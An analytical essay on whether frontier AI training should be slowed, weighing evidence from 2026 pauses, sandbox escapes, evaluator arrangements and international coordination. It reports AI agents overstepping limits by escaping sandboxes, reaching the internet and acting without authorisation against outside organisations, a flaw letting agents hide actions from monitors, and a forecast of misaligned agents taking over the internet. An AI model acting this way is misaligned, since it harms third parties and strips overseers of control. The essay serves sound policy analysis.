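OpenAI paused some of its training twice. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning for models it was preparing to release. OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*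 quotes the company as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October.

The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

Anthropic halted outside hacking tests in August and paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It has since postponed pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, when a model learns its basic abilities from a large body of data. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if its security and alignment work had not progressed enough by January. The company has also paused general releases of new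 frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

The US government had already restricted access to AI models before the letter appeared. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials judged it similarly capable. These interventions affected who could use the models but didn't necessarily slow work on their successors.

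President Donald Trump has since preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which encourages companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator but has no legal force. He praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", according to a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. The United States and China also agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

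### The argument in five claims

The case for a slowdown depends on five claims:

1. Models exceed their limits in ways developers fail to foresee.
2. Models' abilities are growing faster than developers' means of containing and checking them.
3. AI is shortening the time left to catch up.
4. Developers would use a slowdown for safety work.
5. Companies and governments could coordinate a slowdown and verify it.

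A person can accept some of these claims and still oppose a slowdown. For example, if the first were true and the third false, developers might have time to improve their safeguards without delaying any models.

### Do models exceed their limits unexpectedly?

This is the best-supported of the claims. The break-ins involved several developers' models, and victims or outside investigators confirmed some of the most serious cases. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

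Critics can reply that developers should have foreseen much of this. The developers had switched off safeguards, left routes to the internet open and, in OpenAI's case, let a run continue after an alert. If carelessness was the problem, companies could take more care without slowing down.

The reply is partly right, so the break-ins alone are a weak argument for a slowdown. But developers made these mistakes while working at their current speed, under strong pressure to keep up with competitors. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei lists "operational excellence" among the things extra time would improve. Carelessness is also a better explanation of how the agents got out than of why they kept going after recognising that they had no permission.

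### Are abilities outgrowing containment?

Nobody has measured the two rates on a common scale, so the evidence consists of examples. OpenAI's agents reached the internet again less than two days after the company brought its rebuilt package server online in July. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research environments to test the defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws and misconfigured services that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet.

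In a pilot review earlier in the year, outside reviewers from METR and Redwood Research also found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this when they published their findings on 22 October.

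The best counterargument is that the same abilities help defenders. OpenAI's agents found the flaws before an attacker did, and OpenAI repaired them within days. OpenAI also reported that its tests had found no way for agents to trivially reach the internet while hiding from its monitors. Anthropic says it has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. On this view, better models could strengthen containment over time.

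However, finding a flaw doesn't protect users until a fix is released and installed. OpenAI's tests uncovered a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they didn't release a new version at the time, so everyone using the released version remained exposed for months. Models can speed up the search for flaws much more than they speed up the release and installation of fixes, which depend on many people outside AI laboratories.

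The examples therefore show that containment is fragile, but not that it is falling further behind models' abilities. A better test would be to run the same escape exercise on each new model against the developer's latest defences. If each model escaped faster than the last, abilities would be improving faster than containment.

### Is AI shortening the time left?

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the main evidence that AI development is speeding up. A doubling of speed could leave developers too little time to prepare for dangerous models. Suppose models are 30 points on a capability index away from a dangerous level, and developers need 18 months to prepare. At 15 points a year, roughly Anthropic's earlier pace, models would reach that level in 24 months, leaving developers six months to spare. At Anthropic's recent pace of about 29 points a year, models would reach it in a little over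 12 months, and developers would be almost six months late.

A single doubling of the pace of progress could use up the safety margin, even without a self-sustaining loop. But with METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers, models would take about 17 months, and developers would be only one month late.

AI could also speed up the preparations. If it sped up safety work as much as capabilities progress, the 18 months would shrink to about nine, and developers would have three months to spare at Anthropic's recent pace. METR's assessment measured capabilities, so it does not show how much faster safety work is going. Claude agents outperformed researchers in Anthropic's April study of weak supervisors, but their method did not transfer cleanly to larger models. Safety research is harder to automate than optimising training code because it often lacks a reliable score.

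### Which evidence supports which measure?

The break-ins and the acceleration support different policies.

| Measure | Support from the break-ins | Support from the acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating agents and watching them as they work | Strong, because several incidents went unnoticed for days | Weak |
| Prompt disclosure of incidents | Strong, because outsiders uncovered two episodes that OpenAI had not made public | Weak |
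| Assessing models before internal use | Strong, because unreleased models caused some of the worst incidents | Moderate, because unreleased models help build their successors |
| A waiting period before a new model helps build the next | Weak | Moderate, because AI's share of the speed-up is uncertain |
| A limit on the overall rate of progress | Moderate, but only if containment can't keep up | Moderate, but only if faster models are also more dangerous |

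Supporters of an overall limit on AI development need evidence both that models misbehave and that they are improving quickly. If models reliably stayed within their restrictions, faster progress would be less dangerous, although people could still misuse the models and societies might struggle to adapt. If models misbehaved but improved slowly, developers could fix the problems between generations.

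Amodei's most alarming forecast combines the two. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as those at OpenAI but more capable could take over "the entire internet" with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The forecast assumes that alignment will not improve much as models get better at hacking. The evidence is mixed. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra behaves better than its predecessor in everyday work, but AISI found that it completed more unrequested attacks in simulation. Nobody has tested the takeover forecast itself.

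A more direct connection between the two risks is that a misaligned model inside a company might try to corrupt its successor, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns. The break-ins are not evidence of this, since most of the agents were pursuing test results or trying to finish an assignment. But Irregular's experiment with the kelp application showed that an agent retraining a model can accidentally remove a refusal. A developer that lets models do more of the training therefore has more to check in each new model.

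### How much would a waiting period slow things down?

Anthropic has started to apply a small version of the speed limit to itself. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable, though it can still use it for safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own wait could also get longer over time.

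In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He had already compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After reading about the 14 days, he thought slowing to 85 km/h would have been a better comparison. He imagines that six more generations of Claude might follow once full recursive self-improvement begins, in which case the 14-day waits would total 84 days.

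Even 84 days overstates the likely delay, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. If a new model makes research 20% faster than the old one, a company that waits 14 days before using it loses only a little over two days of progress, and one that waits 90 days loses 15. If the new model makes research three times as fast, a company that waits 14 days loses about nine days of progress.

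The rule therefore does little at today's pace and more when each model is a big improvement on the last. This fits Amodei's comparison of the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. If each model had to help build the next, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations in a year, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would allow four to six, which would meaningfully slow an intelligence explosion that would otherwise take weeks. Amodei presumably lists pacing the frontier as a separate element of his law because the wait is a poor way to slow development as it works now.

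### Would developers use the time for safety?

Amodei thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could learn little from them about controlling such behaviour. Researchers now have plenty of examples to study in today's models. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to improve alignment.

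The pauses so far provide some evidence that developers would use a slowdown to work on safety. OpenAI used its 11-day pause in September to look for ways out of its sandboxes and close them. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to security, monitoring and other safety work, according to UA.News, and is moving more than 100 other employees. It now trains sensitive models on isolated groups of machines to make the models harder to steal.

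Almost all of this comes from the companies. The work they describe is also mostly security engineering, which is easier to plan than research into why models break rules. Spending a year closing sandbox exits would make another Hugging Face attack less likely, but it might not change the tendency behind it.

Companies can also continue improving their models during a pause. UA.News reports that Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up for some of the delay, though by no means all of it. A company could postpone a large training run, use the time to find better methods on small models, and apply them when it starts the run in January. To show that a pause had shifted effort towards safety, a company would have to publish how it divided its staff and computing power before and during the pause.

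### Can outsiders verify a slowdown?

Amodei's plan starts with evaluators because companies would have little reason to trust each other's promises without outside checks. Testing finished models is not enough. Apollo Research points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

Anthropic let in six METR employees in October, so evaluators are now at work in at least one company. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was also working with SecureBio and Accenture and had held early talks with Hugging Face. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, METR can say publicly if it thinks Anthropic has removed too much from one of its reports, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed content.

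Anthropic compares these evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that the comparison works against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established practice. He thinks six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and will have to leave much of it unexamined. But six people could probably still check a particular promise, for example by establishing whether a large training run had started before January.

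OpenAI has moved more slowly. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research and METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement does not meet Altman's promise of employee-level access, though he regards it as plausibly enough for the weaker White House accord.

A dispute at OpenAI also raises doubts about how freely its staff can talk to evaluators. In October the company dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes their account.

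Verifying a waiting period would be harder than verifying a delayed training run. Evaluators would need records of what staff used a new model for, and would need to decide which uses count as safety research. For instance, a study of how weak models can supervise strong ones could help make future models both safer and more capable. The company would also have an incentive to decide that a new model did not advance the frontier.

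Evaluators need influence as well as access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators' work may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. Mowshowitz similarly argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company could formally meet requirements for audits and risk reports without changing what it does. A law could give an evaluator's findings consequences that a voluntary arrangement lacks.

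### Can rivals be persuaded to slow down too?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a widespread view in the industry that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, every company would prefer that all of them slow down, but each gains by continuing regardless of what the others do, so without an agreement they all continue.

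This is too pessimistic about short delays, since OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some work in 2026 without waiting for the other. A company would lose much more by delaying for a year. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, even though Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI division, had supported Amodei's proposal.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. His position has the advantage over Amodei's of not delaying safe models. But it relies on each company recognising its own problems in time, and OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until a week after Hugging Face had locked them out.

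According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". A serious argument against slowing down is that if the United States did so and China didn't, the most capable models might come from developers that American evaluators can't inspect, and the world could lose the benefits of faster progress without becoming safer.

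Amodei accepts much of this. He opposes a complete pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and he wants stricter controls on exports of AI chips to preserve the American lead. But he says American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the benefit he hopes for comes from an extra year or two. A slowdown that long would use up the whole lead unless China cooperated or export controls lengthened the lead.

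Cooperation will be difficult on these terms. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper quoted by Alberto, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. The criticism has some merit, because Amodei is asking China to agree to limits while asking the United States to restrict China's supply of chips. The hotline is a useful first step, but sharing information about incidents requires much less trust than agreeing to train models more slowly.

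Open-weight models, which anyone can run without safeguards, create a similar problem. If their developers kept working while the leaders slowed down, they could close the gap of four to seven months that AISI found in hacking ability. But a slowdown might also hold these developers back, because some of them improve their models by distillation, or training on the outputs of a stronger model. Whether the gap shrank would depend largely on how much they rely on the leaders. Willison quotes Anthropic as calling for a crackdown on large-scale distillation while denying that it has ever advocated a ban on open-weight models.

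Some opponents worry more about the regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, argues that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss how to align the officials who would control it. He also thinks companies that can afford large legal teams would write the rules and keep newcomers out.

Rules that apply only to the most expensive models would spare most new companies, but not those trying to build frontier models. Amodei has tried to answer part of this objection by saying that the federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits. This goes further than the draft bill Anthropic had earlier shared with Congress, which would have overridden significant parts of state law.

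### Did Anthropic speed up while calling for a slowdown?

The charge is accurate for the period METR studied. Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and the company finished training another in September or October, around the time of Amodei's first essay. On 19 November it raised $81.3 billion by selling shares, and much of their value depends on continued progress.

Amodei's defence is that a leading company can pull the rest of the industry towards safer practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He also says that the strategy works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, which weakens the case for staying ahead. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic encourages its competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that the safety standard it sets is still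 far too low.

The delay to the next model is a better answer than the argument about leadership, because Anthropic gives something up by delaying. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. But six weeks is small compared with the acceleration. Even if Anthropic made no progress during that time, its acceleration factor over a full year would fall only from about 1.9 to 1.7. To return to its earlier annual rate, it would have to make no progress for about 25 weeks of the year.
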